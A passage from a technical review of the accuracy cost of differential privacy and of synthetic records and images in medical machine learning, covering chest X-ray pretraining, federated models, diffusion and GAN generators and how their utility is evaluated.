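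A developer can also accept a larger ε, but the noise may fall less than the formula suggests. On CheXpert, raising ε from 1 to 9 reduced the noise multiplier only from 1.12 to 0.57.

### Results from 74 studies

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the review cited above, covers 74 studies that applied differential privacy to medical models. Performance usually stayed close to that of the non-private model at an ε near 10, especially for images, but often fell substantially at an ε near 1. It fell most on small or varied datasets. The table shows some of these studies' results in percent, with ε in brackets.

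| Data | Measure | No privacy | Strict budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUROC | 99.7 | 92 (0.5) | 99.3 (8.0) |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 90 | 84 (0.5) | 87 (7.9) |
| Tabular data | AUROC | 98 | 70 (1) | 92 (10) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99 | 88 (0.9) | 95 (7.5) |
| Skin images | Accuracy | 69 | 43 (3) | 61 (10) |
| Brain MRI, federated | Accuracy | 90.1 | 81.6 (1) | 90 (10) |
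| Intensive-care time series, federated | Accuracy | 88 | 75 (2) | 78 (10) |
| Tissue slides, federated | Accuracy | 82 | 81 (2.9) | 78 (10) |

The tissue-slide model scored three points higher with the stricter privacy budget, even though a stricter budget adds more noise. The extra noise is unlikely to have caused the improvement, so the two runs probably differed by chance or in some other setting. Other differences of a few points in the table could have the same cause.

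The review by Mohammadi and colleagues describes chest X-rays and CT as fairly robust, and skin images, tissue slides and speech as more fragile. This difference may reflect the size of the datasets more than the type of data. The review attributes the larger losses mainly to smaller datasets or more variable inputs, and the studies don't separate these two causes. A fair test would train models on the same number of patients for each type of data.

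One chest X-ray study in the review tested its models at other institutions and found almost no loss from differential privacy. AUROC ranged from 68 to 90 without it and from 67 to 89 with it, whether ε was about 1 or about 10. The reviewers suggest that the noise may act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting peculiarities of the hospital where it was trained.

Many of the studies leave out information that a reader needs to interpret ε, often including δ, the clipping norm, the noise multiplier and the number of passes through the data. The review lists 29 studies that used DP-SGD, eight of which had no identifiable accounting method. Five of those eight are among the nine federated studies. Without the accounting method, nobody can check whether a model achieved the ε that its developers report.

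An ε near 10 also calls for some caution because of the factor of 22,000 it allows. The review's preprint called this level of privacy "strong", but the published abstract calls it "moderate". *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, the study behind the abdominal CT figures, describes choosing a privacy budget as a policy decision that attack experiments can inform.

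### Five starting points for one chest X-ray model

The 2026 pretraining study is a much better test of what determines the loss of accuracy, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues kept the network and training procedure largely the same and changed the initial weights. They used 591,884 X-rays in five datasets from four countries. The task was to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a partly collapsed lung and pneumonia, and to identify X-rays with no finding.

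The network started from one of five sets of parameters:

- random values
- pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs
- DINOv3, which learned from about 1.7 billion web images without labels
- pretraining on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR
- the same pretraining on MIMIC-CXR, but with DP-SGD

They then trained each version on each dataset without differential privacy and at four privacy budgets. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five datasets, and the losses are calculated from the unrounded averages.

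| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 | Loss at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 17.8 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 7.3 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 5.1 |

The four pretrained versions were within three points of each other without privacy, but as much as 15 points apart under the strictest privacy budget. A developer who compared them only without privacy would see little reason to choose the one pretrained on chest X-rays over the one pretrained on photographs, and the wrong choice would greatly reduce accuracy once noise was added.

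This is clearest on VinDr-CXR, the smallest dataset. At ε ≤ 1, the score of the model pretrained on ImageNet fell from 88.5 to 59.4, while that of the model with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining fell only from 94.3 to 90.5.

The best version's sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and its specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. The private model would miss about three more of every 100 patients with a finding and raise six more false alarms among every 100 without it.

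#### Why a looser budget helped so little

Raising the privacy budget ε from 1 to 9 recovered only one of the 5.1 points lost. The ImageNet and DINOv3 versions still lost 12.0 and 10.3 points at ε ≤ 9, which fits poorly with the review's finding that losses are usually modest near ε = 10.

One reason is that the noise fell by only about half. Another may be that private training differed from non-private training in other ways. It included clipping and left out the random flips and rotations used on images in non-private training. For the two versions with chest X-ray pretraining, it also used half the learning rate. A run with clipping but no noise, and otherwise identical settings, would show how much of the loss comes from the noise.

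#### Is it the images or the labels?

DINOv3 was pretrained without labels, so its lead over ImageNet pretraining suggests that the pretraining method matters. But the type of image mattered more. At ε ≤ 1, switching from ImageNet to DINOv3 gained 6.4 points, while switching from ImageNet to chest X-rays gained 15.3.

This comparison favours the chest X-ray versions because they had already learned to detect the same five findings and kept the final layer that did so, while the ImageNet and DINOv3 versions started with an untrained final layer. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after its first pass through the data, and all seven had started from chest X-ray versions. On CheXpert, the version with private pretraining did not improve after its first pass at any of the four budgets.

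So the loss was only 5.1 points partly because the pretrained model was already a working classifier and needed little further training. A hospital that wants to detect a disease absent from the pretraining labels can expect a larger loss. It would also need to test the pretrained model without further training to see what private training adds.

#### What if the pretraining data needs protection too?

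The guarantee behind the 5.1-point loss covers only the data used in the second stage, not the MIMIC-CXR patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining. Pretraining with DP-SGD as well, at an ε of 7.93 per image, lowered AUROC by about another five points at every privacy budget. With both stages private and the second at ε ≤ 1, the model reached an AUROC of 77.2, which is 9.9 points below the best non-private model. This larger loss is the relevant one for developers who have to protect everyone whose X-rays went into the model.

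Private pretraining still beat pretraining on ImageNet photographs in all 20 combinations of dataset and privacy budget, and it beat DINOv3, which was also pretrained on photographs, in 18. When the second stage of training was not private, DINOv3 did better on every dataset. A hospital or company that released a privately pretrained medical network would therefore mainly help others who also train privately.

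#### Training fewer parameters

On two of the datasets, the researchers also tried LoRA, which trains small additions to a fixed network. With differential privacy, LoRA beat full training in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. At ε ≤ 1, the model with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining lost 1.8 points on VinDr-CXR and 2.5 on CheXpert with LoRA, compared with 3.8 and 5.5 with full training.

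Training only the final layer requires far less noise, but it helped less than LoRA, with an average gain of 2.1 points. The final layer can only use the features that the fixed network already provides. Reducing the number of parameters doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Roughly halving the size of the whole network changed AUROC by 1.7 points on average, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

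#### Performance at a new hospital

The researchers also trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. For the version with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining, privacy at ε ≤ 1 lowered the average AUROC from 80.3 to 76.5, a somewhat smaller loss than on test data from the datasets it was trained on. This version led on every dataset except a German one, mainly from intensive care, where it scored 66.2 and the version pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.4. Its pretraining images came from emergency department patients in MIMIC-CXR, so pretraining on the right kind of image may not be enough if the patients are very different.

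#### Did privacy improve calibration?

The study measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates across groups of predictions with similar risk. A lower value means better calibration. For the version with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining, the error fell from 17.2 without privacy to 8.4 at ε ≤ 1. It also fell for the other four versions.

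Clipping, rather than noise, probably made the predicted risks more reliable. The training gave extra weight to patients with a finding so that the model wouldn't miss rare diseases. If pneumonia occurs in 2% of images, each image with it counts 49 times as much as one without. This weighting makes a model overstate the risk. Clipping limits the influence of the heavily weighted cases, so it probably undid some of the overstatement. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the improvement in all five versions.

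The network that started from random values had the lowest calibration error at ε ≤ 1 (5.8), but it could barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A model that assigns everyone the average risk can be well calibrated and still be useless for diagnosis. A fairer comparison would recalibrate the private and non-private models in the same way before measuring both.

### Where the accuracy is lost

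Noise could damage the features that a network extracts from an X-ray, or it could leave them intact and damage only the final layer, which turns them into a diagnosis. Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, tried to distinguish the two. They took each privately trained network, fixed everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer without noise. If the new layer does much better than the original, the features still contained information that the private model did not use.

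The table shows AUROC on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, at the strictest budget.

| Pretraining | ε | No privacy | Private model | Private features, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 88.8 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| DINOv3 | 0.7 | 89.5 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.7 | 90.0 | 83.9 | 87.2 |

Replacing the final layer recovered roughly half of the loss. For pneumonia, which appears in only about 5% of the images, it recovered around ten points in all three cases. The same pattern appeared on two other datasets.

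The new layer learned from patient data without any privacy protection, so a hospital would need to train it privately too. The study leaves measuring the resulting loss of accuracy to future work. It is encouraging that training only the final layer beat full training in 10 of the 12 earlier comparisons within the same budget.

It's also unclear how much the private training contributed to these features. With ImageNet pretraining, the new final layer scored 82.7, 81.9 and 82.5 as the privacy budget went from loose to strict. Because the scores barely changed with the amount of noise, they might mostly reflect what the network learned before training on PadChest. Training a new final layer on the original pretrained network would settle this.

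The researchers also measured the features' effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. It did not fall steadily as the privacy budget got stricter, as it should have if noise simply destroyed detail. With ImageNet it fell from 7.8 without privacy to 3.4 at an ε of 8.6, then rose to 9.2 at an ε of 1.0. With DINOv3 it rose from 2.8 to 5.1 and then fell to 3.9. Across the private models, neither the effective dimension nor the distance the features had moved from their starting point correlated much with AUROC.

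The ε values reported in this study may be slightly too low, because they cover training only up to the selected version of each model. By the reasoning in the pretraining study, they should cover the whole training run.

### Noise in federated and multimodal models

A federation of hospitals can need much more noise than a single hospital with the same patients. Suppose $K$ equally large hospitals average their gradients after every step, and each adds enough noise to protect its own patients from the server. Each has $N/K$ patients, so by the approximate rule its noise is $K$ times as large as with pooled data. Averaging $K$ independent sets of noise reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so the shared model has $\sqrt{K}$ times as much noise as with pooled training, or five times as much for 25 hospitals.

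Secure aggregation can avoid this penalty, because each hospital then only needs to add a small share of the noise.

There is little evidence on how much differential privacy reduces accuracy in practice. The review describes four federated studies with results near an ε of 5 to 10 in enough detail to identify them, and accuracy in those studies fell by 0.1 to 10 points. Few federated studies test several privacy budgets, and the reviewers found little work on combining several kinds of data under differential privacy.

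In a multimodal model, clipping could weaken the training signal from one type of data because another type has larger gradients. DP-SGD normally clips a patient's whole gradient, across all the encoders. Suppose the X-ray encoder's gradient has a length of 10 and the blood-test encoder's has a length of 0.5. With a clipping norm of 1, both shrink to about a tenth of their length, so the blood-test gradient falls to 0.05. In a model with only blood tests, it would have stayed at 0.5. The noise on each parameter is the same in both cases, so the multimodal model may learn little from the blood tests. Clipping each encoder separately could help, though the total noise would then have to be scaled to the combined limits.

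#### A survival model with noisy embeddings

The cancer-survival model of Kar and colleagues is one of the few multimodal models tested at several privacy budgets. It uses vertical federation, and the sites protect patients from the server by clipping and adding noise to the embeddings rather than adding noise to the gradients. The table gives the concordance index, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

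| ε | Two data types, pooled | Two data types, federated | Three data types, pooled | Three data types, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.752 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.662 |
| 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.565 | 0.741 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.559 | 0.732 | 0.537 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.547 | 0.737 | 0.539 |

The federated model with two data types lost only 0.020 at an ε of 10, but both federated models performed close to chance at an ε of 1. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes the model as robust under strict privacy constraints.

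Noise on embeddings is especially damaging because each patient's embedding receives the full noise, while DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size. The embeddings here have 512 numbers and a length of at most 1, so noise with a multiplier of 1 would have a length of about 23. Each additional site also sends another noisy embedding. Adding the third data type lowered the federated score by 0.017 without privacy and by 0.050 at an ε of 10, so under noise, an extra data type may hurt more than it helps.

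The pooled model lost little accuracy, even though its embeddings had noise too. Kar and colleagues again attribute the gap to the splitting of information across sites, but this explains it no better than it explained the gap without noise. The two versions used different learning rates and may also have applied the noise differently, so these results don't show that vertical federation makes a model more sensitive to noise.

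The stated budgets also understate the privacy loss. The paper's derivation requires a constant of 2 in the rule for the noise, but the experiments used 1, which by the same rule makes the true ε twice the stated value. The rule also assumes that an observer doesn't know whose data is in each batch. In vertical federation, the server does know, because it has to match the patients' embeddings to their outcomes. A correct calculation would require more noise for the same ε, and the federated model already performed poorly with the noise used in the experiments.

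## Can synthetic patient records replace real ones for training?

A model trained only on synthetic records can predict almost as well as one trained on real patients. In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney disease with an AUROC of 0.70 after training on synthetic records and 0.73 after training on real ones. The loss in accuracy varies a lot between generators, though, and is often larger when the generator has to satisfy differential privacy.

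### How generators make records

A generator learns from real patient records which combinations of values are likely, then draws new combinations at random. All generators reproduce rare diseases poorly, because a diagnosis that appears in 20 of 100,000 patients has almost no effect on the training error. Their other weaknesses depend on how they work.

**Copulas** are a statistical method that models the distribution of each variable separately, then how the variables move together. A Gaussian copula describes these relationships with correlations, so it can miss a relationship that holds only in some patients, such as a drug being dangerous only when the kidneys work poorly.

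**Generative adversarial networks (GANs)** train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator to make its records harder to distinguish from real ones. The generator may end up producing only a few common types of patient that the discriminator reliably mistakes for real, a failure called mode collapse. CTGAN, a version for tables, counteracts this by training the generator to produce records with specified categories, including rare ones.

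**Variational autoencoders** compress each record into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the record from it. The part that rebuilds records can then generate synthetic ones from random lists. Compression preserves common patterns better than rare ones, so the synthetic records can be too close to average and include too few unusual cases.

**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise from records in small steps, and can then generate a new patient record from pure noise. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* (Miletic and Sariyar, 2025), a review of 115 studies, describes these models as robust to mode collapse but needing a lot of computation to run.

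**Autoregressive models**, which include language models, write a record one item at a time. An item can be a diagnosis code, a measurement or a word in a clinical note. The model gives a history of $T$ items the probability

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Generating each item in a patient record from all the items before it suits data in which order matters. But the model also generated those earlier items, so small errors can accumulate until the end of a long history no longer fits its beginning.

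### Realistic records aren't necessarily useful

Fidelity is how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. The utility of a synthetic dataset is how well a model trained on it performs on real patients.

Synthetic records can score perfectly on column-by-column fidelity and still lose the relationships between columns that a model needs to learn. Suppose 20 of 100 real patients have kidney disease and 20 have high creatinine, with 16 patients in both groups. A generator that learned each column separately would reproduce both totals, but only about four of 100 synthetic patients would have both. Kidney disease would then be equally common with high creatinine (4 of 20) and without it (16 of 80), so a model trained on these records would not learn to predict kidney disease from creatinine.

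Comparing pairs of columns would reveal this error, but it could still miss a link between three variables or events in the wrong order. Another common check is to train a classifier to tell synthetic patients from real ones. An AUROC near 0.5 is good here because it means the classifier can't tell them apart.

The generator whose records are hardest to tell from real ones isn't always the best for training. *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* (Hernandez, Osorio-Marulanda et al., 2025) tested five generators on a cardiovascular dataset with 70,000 records. A classifier could easily recognise the records from a nonparametric copula (AUROC 0.95), but models trained on them came closest to models trained on real data. CTGAN's records were harder to recognise (AUROC 0.78) but less useful for training. A classifier can exploit any oddity in synthetic records,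 such as ages with too many decimal places, even one that doesn't affect prediction.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

The direct way to measure utility is called train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR):

1. Divide the real patients into a training group and a test group, with all of a patient's records in the same group.
2. Fit the generator to the training group only, and choose its settings without looking at the test group.
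3. Generate synthetic patients and train a predictive model on them.
4. Train the same kind of model, with the same amount of tuning, on the real training group. This is the control.
5. Test both models on the real test group and calculate the difference.
6. Repeat with new random starts and new divisions of the patients, because the same generator can produce a better or worse dataset each time.

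Without a control model trained on real data, an AUROC of 0.70 could mean that the synthetic data are poor or that the disease is hard to predict. In the diabetes study, the score was low mostly because the disease is hard to predict, since training on real data only raised the AUROC to 0.73.

Testing on synthetic patients can overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a blood marker is raised in 60% of patients who develop kidney disease and 30% of those who don't, but the generator exaggerates these rates to 90% and 10%. A model that uses only this marker would have an AUROC of 0.90 on synthetic patients and 0.65 on real ones.

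The exaggeration also shows why TSTR should include calibration. A model trained on real data would have the same AUROC of 0.65, because both models rank patients with a raised marker above those without one. But if 20% of all patients develop kidney disease, the true risk with a raised marker is 33%, while the model trained on synthetic data would predict 69%. None of the three evaluations described below lists calibration as a measure of utility.

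Testing on synthetic patients can also make a model look worse. Ortuño and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's sex from the other data. Models trained on synthetic patients and tested on real ones had AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.80, while those trained on real patients and tested on synthetic ones had AUROCs of about 0.60 to 0.72. The researchers suggest that the generator strengthened the differences between the sexes, but stronger differences should have made the synthetic patients easier to classify.

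*Fitting the generator to the test group* also inflates the result. In the extreme case, the generator copies its input, and the "synthetic" records include the test patients. The model trained on those records is then tested on patients it was trained on, while the control is not, so synthetic data could even appear to outperform real data.

A generator that copied the training records, but none of the test records, would lose no accuracy on TSTR (train on synthetic, test on real) while providing no privacy. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) used such a copy as a baseline, scoring the real training data as if it were synthetic and comparing each generator's scores with the result.

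Researchers often test prediction, but not always in this way. In Miletic and Sariyar's review, 86% of the studies measured predictive performance, a category that includes training on real records and testing on synthetic ones. Fifty-six percent checked whether the synthetic records were clinically plausible.

### The diabetes study

Ortuño and colleagues used the records of 908,673 people in Andalusia who were diagnosed with diabetes as adults between 2003 and 2022. Each record contained the patient's sex and, for each visit in order, the patient's age and diagnoses. The records had no laboratory values, images or notes.

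The generator combined a sequence autoencoder with adversarial training. The researchers trained it on 80% of the patients and kept the other 20% as the test group. Each run took about three and a half days and produced 800,000 synthetic patients. The researchers discarded about 12% of these, most often because they lacked the diabetes diagnosis that every real patient had.

The task was to predict, from a patient's history up to their diabetes diagnosis, whether they would later develop chronic kidney disease. The fall in AUROC from 0.73 to 0.70 is a relative loss of 4.1%, which Ortuño and colleagues consider acceptable because it is below a 5% limit suggested in earlier work. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the model lost 0.03 of its 0.23 advantage over guessing, or 13%. The 5% limit is especially lenient for weak models, since one with an AUROC of 0.60 could drop to 0.57 and lose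 almost a third of its advantage.

Both models relied on similar information. Their rankings of the most important predictors had an agreement score of 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 means identical, although models trained on different parts of the same dataset scored above 0.95.

Adding synthetic patients to the real ones didn't improve prediction. This is unsurprising, because there were already many real patients and the generator had no other source of information about diabetes. Ortuño and colleagues suggest that synthetic patients may still help when real data are scarce.

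#### What the fidelity scores missed

Diagnosis rates in the real and synthetic records had a correlation of 0.989, but the root-mean-square relative error was 65%. The correlation mostly reflects common diseases, and the errors were much larger for diagnoses that affected fewer than 5% of patients. Without these rarer diagnoses, the error was still 46%.

The models had to predict kidney disease, the diagnosis that differed most between real and synthetic patients. If it was more or less common in the synthetic patients, the risks predicted by the model trained on synthetic records would also be wrong, and its AUROC would not reflect that error.

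The generator also poorly reproduced the ages at which men and women received diagnoses. In the real data, women received more diagnoses than men in early adulthood and later life, and men received more between about 45 and 65. Ortuño and colleagues measured how far this pattern in each synthetic dataset was from the pattern in the real data. Different samples of the real data were about 0.01 apart, while real and synthetic data were about 0.44 apart on average.

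This distance varied widely even between datasets that the same generator produced from the same patients. The dataset with the best score for links between variables (0.971) had the worst curve, at a distance of 0.64, while another with almost the same score (0.970) had a distance of only 0.25. A hospital that chose by this standard score would have released the dataset with the least plausible timing.

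#### Privacy results

An attack that tried to identify which patients were in the training data did no better than chance on the generator's raw output. After the researchers removed implausible synthetic patients, the attack's AUROC was 0.39, which an attacker could turn into 0.61 by reversing every guess. Ortuño and colleagues consider this signal too weak to be useful. About a fifth of the raw synthetic records matched a real one, but almost all of these described people with very few recorded diagnoses, who are hard to tell apart in the real data too.

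The generator was trained with a differentially private method, but the description of the training doesn't include a privacy budget, so the strength of the privacy guarantee is unknown.

### Is there a best generator?

Nanevski and colleagues compared 11 generators on nine tabular datasets, using 33 measures of fidelity, utility and privacy. No generator was best at all three. TabDiff (a diffusion model) and adversarial random forests (a method based on decision trees) tended to do well on fidelity and utility. The three generators with differential privacy ranked as the most private and generally did worst on fidelity and utility.

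The scores differed more between datasets than between generators. Dataset properties such as size and the share of patients with the outcome did not predict which generator would be best, though nine datasets are too few to rule out a relationship. For now, a hospital has to try several generators on its own data.

Their datasets are only partly suited to testing clinical use. One is used to predict income from US census data, and two are used to predict a person's race. The "real" heart-failure data were themselves synthetic. For most combinations of generator and dataset, the researchers ran the generator only once. They measured utility only by F1, averaged over the classes.

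Hernandez and colleagues, by contrast, found that their diffusion model, a different program from TabDiff, was among the worst generators for fidelity and utility. It did reasonably well at predicting categories, but its errors on numerical variables were far larger than those of any other generator. They used default settings throughout, so better tuning might have changed the ranking. Either way, knowing whether a generator is a diffusion model or a GAN isn't enough to predict how useful its records will be.

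Neither comparison included images, notes or multimodal data. A synthetic patient for a multimodal model needs an X-ray, a note and blood results that belong together. If separate generators produce them, each may look realistic while the links between them are lost, which is the creatinine problem on a larger scale. OmniMed-FL's template notes had this weakness because they matched the X-rays only by diagnosis.

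### What does a formal privacy guarantee cost?

Synthetic records can still expose patients, but most researchers don't measure the risk. In Miletic and Sariyar's review, only 30% of the studies included any privacy evaluation. About 6% used differential privacy, often without stating ε.

Developers can make a GAN private by protecting only the discriminator, because the generator never receives real patient records. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* describes two ways to do this.

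The first adds noise to the discriminator's gradients, much as DP-SGD does for a predictive model.

*Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (2018) applied this to the diagnosis codes of 46,520 intensive-care patients. The other method in the 2022 review divides the real patients among many "teacher" discriminators, which vote on whether a record looks real. Each patient is assigned to only one teacher and can change at most one vote, so a little noise in the vote count hides any one patient's influence. In PATE-GAN, which uses this method, a "student" discriminator learns from the noisy votes, and the generator learns from the student.

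Once a private generator has produced its records, anyone can train any number of models on them without weakening the privacy guarantee. But the generator has to learn the whole record under the same privacy budget, while a private predictive model only has to learn one task.

*Generation of Differentially Private Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records* (Chin-Cheong, Sutter and Vogt, 2020) used a GAN to produce records for a yes-or-no prediction task. Without privacy, models trained on the synthetic records came within 3 to 5% of the real-data baseline. The loss was much larger with differential privacy. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists an AUROC of 80.0 without privacy, 66.1 at ε = 1 and 67.8 at ε = 10. Raising ε tenfold recovered less than two of the 14 points lost, so, as in the chest X-ray study, the amount of noise may not explain most of the loss.

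In a newer comparison, Hernandez and colleagues ran each of their five generators with and without differential privacy at ε = 1, on data about leukaemia (1,540 patients), stroke (38,962 records) and cardiovascular disease. The table shows the average gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between models trained on real data and models trained on synthetic data. Each cell gives the gap without differential privacy first, then the gap with it.

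| Generator | Leukaemia | Stroke | Cardiovascular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric copula | 3.9 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 7.0 | 5.3 → 5.4 |
| Gaussian copula | 8.7 → 29.7 | 11.0 → 30.6 | 8.6 → 37.5 |
| CTGAN | 12.9 → 14.2 | 8.9 → 9.3 | 6.6 → 6.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.6 → 6.3 | 8.7 → 10.8 | 11.6 → 11.4 |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 → 12.2 | 11.4 → 18.3 | 9.0 → 12.5 |

At the same ε, adding privacy widened the gap by almost 29 points for one generator and not at all for another. Noise should hurt performance a lot with only 1,232 training patients, yet CTGAN lost little on the leukaemia data. This is weak evidence that CTGAN tolerates noise, because it had the largest gap even without noise and may have had little room to get worse.

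These gaps are averages over models that predict every categorical variable in the dataset, so they don't show the loss on the one outcome a doctor cares about. They are also absolute differences, so if a model trained on synthetic records beat the one trained on real records, the difference would still appear as a loss.

The nonparametric copula was the most useful generator, but without differential privacy it also leaked the most. An attack based on finding synthetic records very close to a known patient had success rates of 31%, 56% and 39% on the three datasets, compared with at most about 5% for the other generators. Differential privacy reduced the copula's rates to 7%, 30% and 8%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the cardiovascular data.

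Nanevski and colleagues tried privacy budgets (ε) between 0.5 and 2.0 for two private GANs and kept whichever gave the best predictions on each dataset. The loosest budget, 2.0, won in only three of 12 cases, although it should usually have done best. For predicting falls in hospital, one GAN did best at 2.0 and the other at 0.7. Chance differences between runs probably mattered more than ε within this range. Choosing a budget this way also uses the patients' data, so the true privacy loss is higher than the stated ε unless the developers account for every run.

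## Can synthetic medical images replace or supplement real ones?

Classifiers trained only on synthetic X-rays or CT scans often perform nearly as well as those trained on real ones. In the comparisons below, their AUROC ranged from 0.056 lower to slightly higher. Developers get larger improvements by adding synthetic images to real ones, but they still need patients' images, so those gains don't show that protecting privacy doesn't reduce accuracy.

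### From a report to an X-ray

Most recent generators of medical images are diffusion models that follow a text prompt. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) describe one, RoentGen-v2, in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with the radiologist's written conclusion.

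Training such a model takes three steps, repeated many times:

1. An encoder compresses an X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$.
2. The computer mixes the grid with random noise, $\epsilon$. At noise level $t$, the result is $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise level rises.
3. The network receives $z_t$, the noise level and the text $c$, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$.

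To make a new X-ray, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, over 75 steps in RoentGen-v2. A decoder then turns the grid back into an image. At each step the network makes one prediction with the text and one without it ($\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

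RoentGen-v2 uses $w = 4$. If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the model uses $0.2 + 4 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 0.6$. A larger $w$ makes images fit their prompts better but also tends to make them more alike.

The prompt used to generate an image can also serve as its report, giving an image-text pair for multimodal training. The image's diagnosis labels come from the real report on which the prompt was based. Moroianu and colleagues wrote eight prompts from each real report, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They used existing classifiers to discard images whose apparent sex, race or age didn't match the prompt, and kept 565,154 images.

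### Replacement, addition and pretraining

A developer can train on synthetic images instead of real ones (replacement), mix the two (addition), or train on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards (pretraining). Only replacement lets the developer train without access to patients' images. Training the generator still requires real images, but the hospital that holds them can do it.

Moroianu and colleagues compared all three with ordinary training on 66,760 real X-rays. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight labels. The training images come from MIMIC-CXR, and the other four datasets come from other institutions.

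| Test data | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | similar to mixed | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

The synthetic-only model scored 0.016 lower than the real-only model on familiar data. On the outside datasets, it matched or beat the real-only model once it was trained on about 300,000 images. This may be because the real-only model learned peculiarities of one hospital's images that the generator doesn't reproduce, though nobody tested this.

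Even the synthetic-only model relied on some real X-rays, because Moroianu and colleagues used 1,295 real validation images to choose the best version of every classifier. A developer without access to patient images would have to ask the hospital to run that validation.

### Replacement on CT scans

In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-Aware Synthetic Chest CT*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) designed a generator that a hospital can use without retraining it. The task was to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries, on single CT slices. They first trained an encoder and a diffusion model on unlabelled scans from 934 patients. The encoder summarises a slice as 512 numbers, and the diffusion model turns a summary back into a slice. A hospital then encodes its own labelled slices, estimates how the summaries are distributed with and without an embolism, draws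 new summaries from each distribution and decodes them into synthetic slices.

On the RSNA dataset, which also supplied the generator's training scans, AUROC was 0.872 with real training slices and 0.862 with synthetic ones. On RadFusion, a Stanford dataset not used to train the generator, AUROC fell from 0.928 with real slices to 0.872 with synthetic ones. This larger drop is more relevant to a hospital using a generator trained elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the generator couldn't reproduce features specific to the Stanford scans, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

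The small loss on RSNA also looks worse when measured by missed clots. Sensitivity fell from 94.5% to 90.1%, so the classifier missed 99 of the 1,000 positive slices instead of 55, while specificity rose from 66.0% to 69.1%. A lower threshold might recover the missed slices but produce more false alarms. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 4,000 test slices as independent, although the slices came from only 91 patients.

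When Thalhammer and colleagues drew each of the 512 numbers separately, losing the correlations between them, AUROC on RSNA fell to 0.843. Synthetic records have the same problem when they lose the relationship between creatinine and kidney disease. A single bell-shaped distribution that included the correlations scored 0.865, no worse than the default method. It may also be better for privacy, because the default method makes each new summary by slightly altering one real slice's summary. Neither method has a formal privacy guarantee.

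### Can a general-purpose generator do it?

A developer could avoid using hospital X-rays by generating synthetic ones with a commercial image generator. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, tried this with Google's Nano Banana. They generated 300 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, and trained a classifier on 220. It reached an AUROC of 0.792 on one real dataset, compared with 0.845 for a classifier trained on the same number of real X-rays. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.877 and 0.908.

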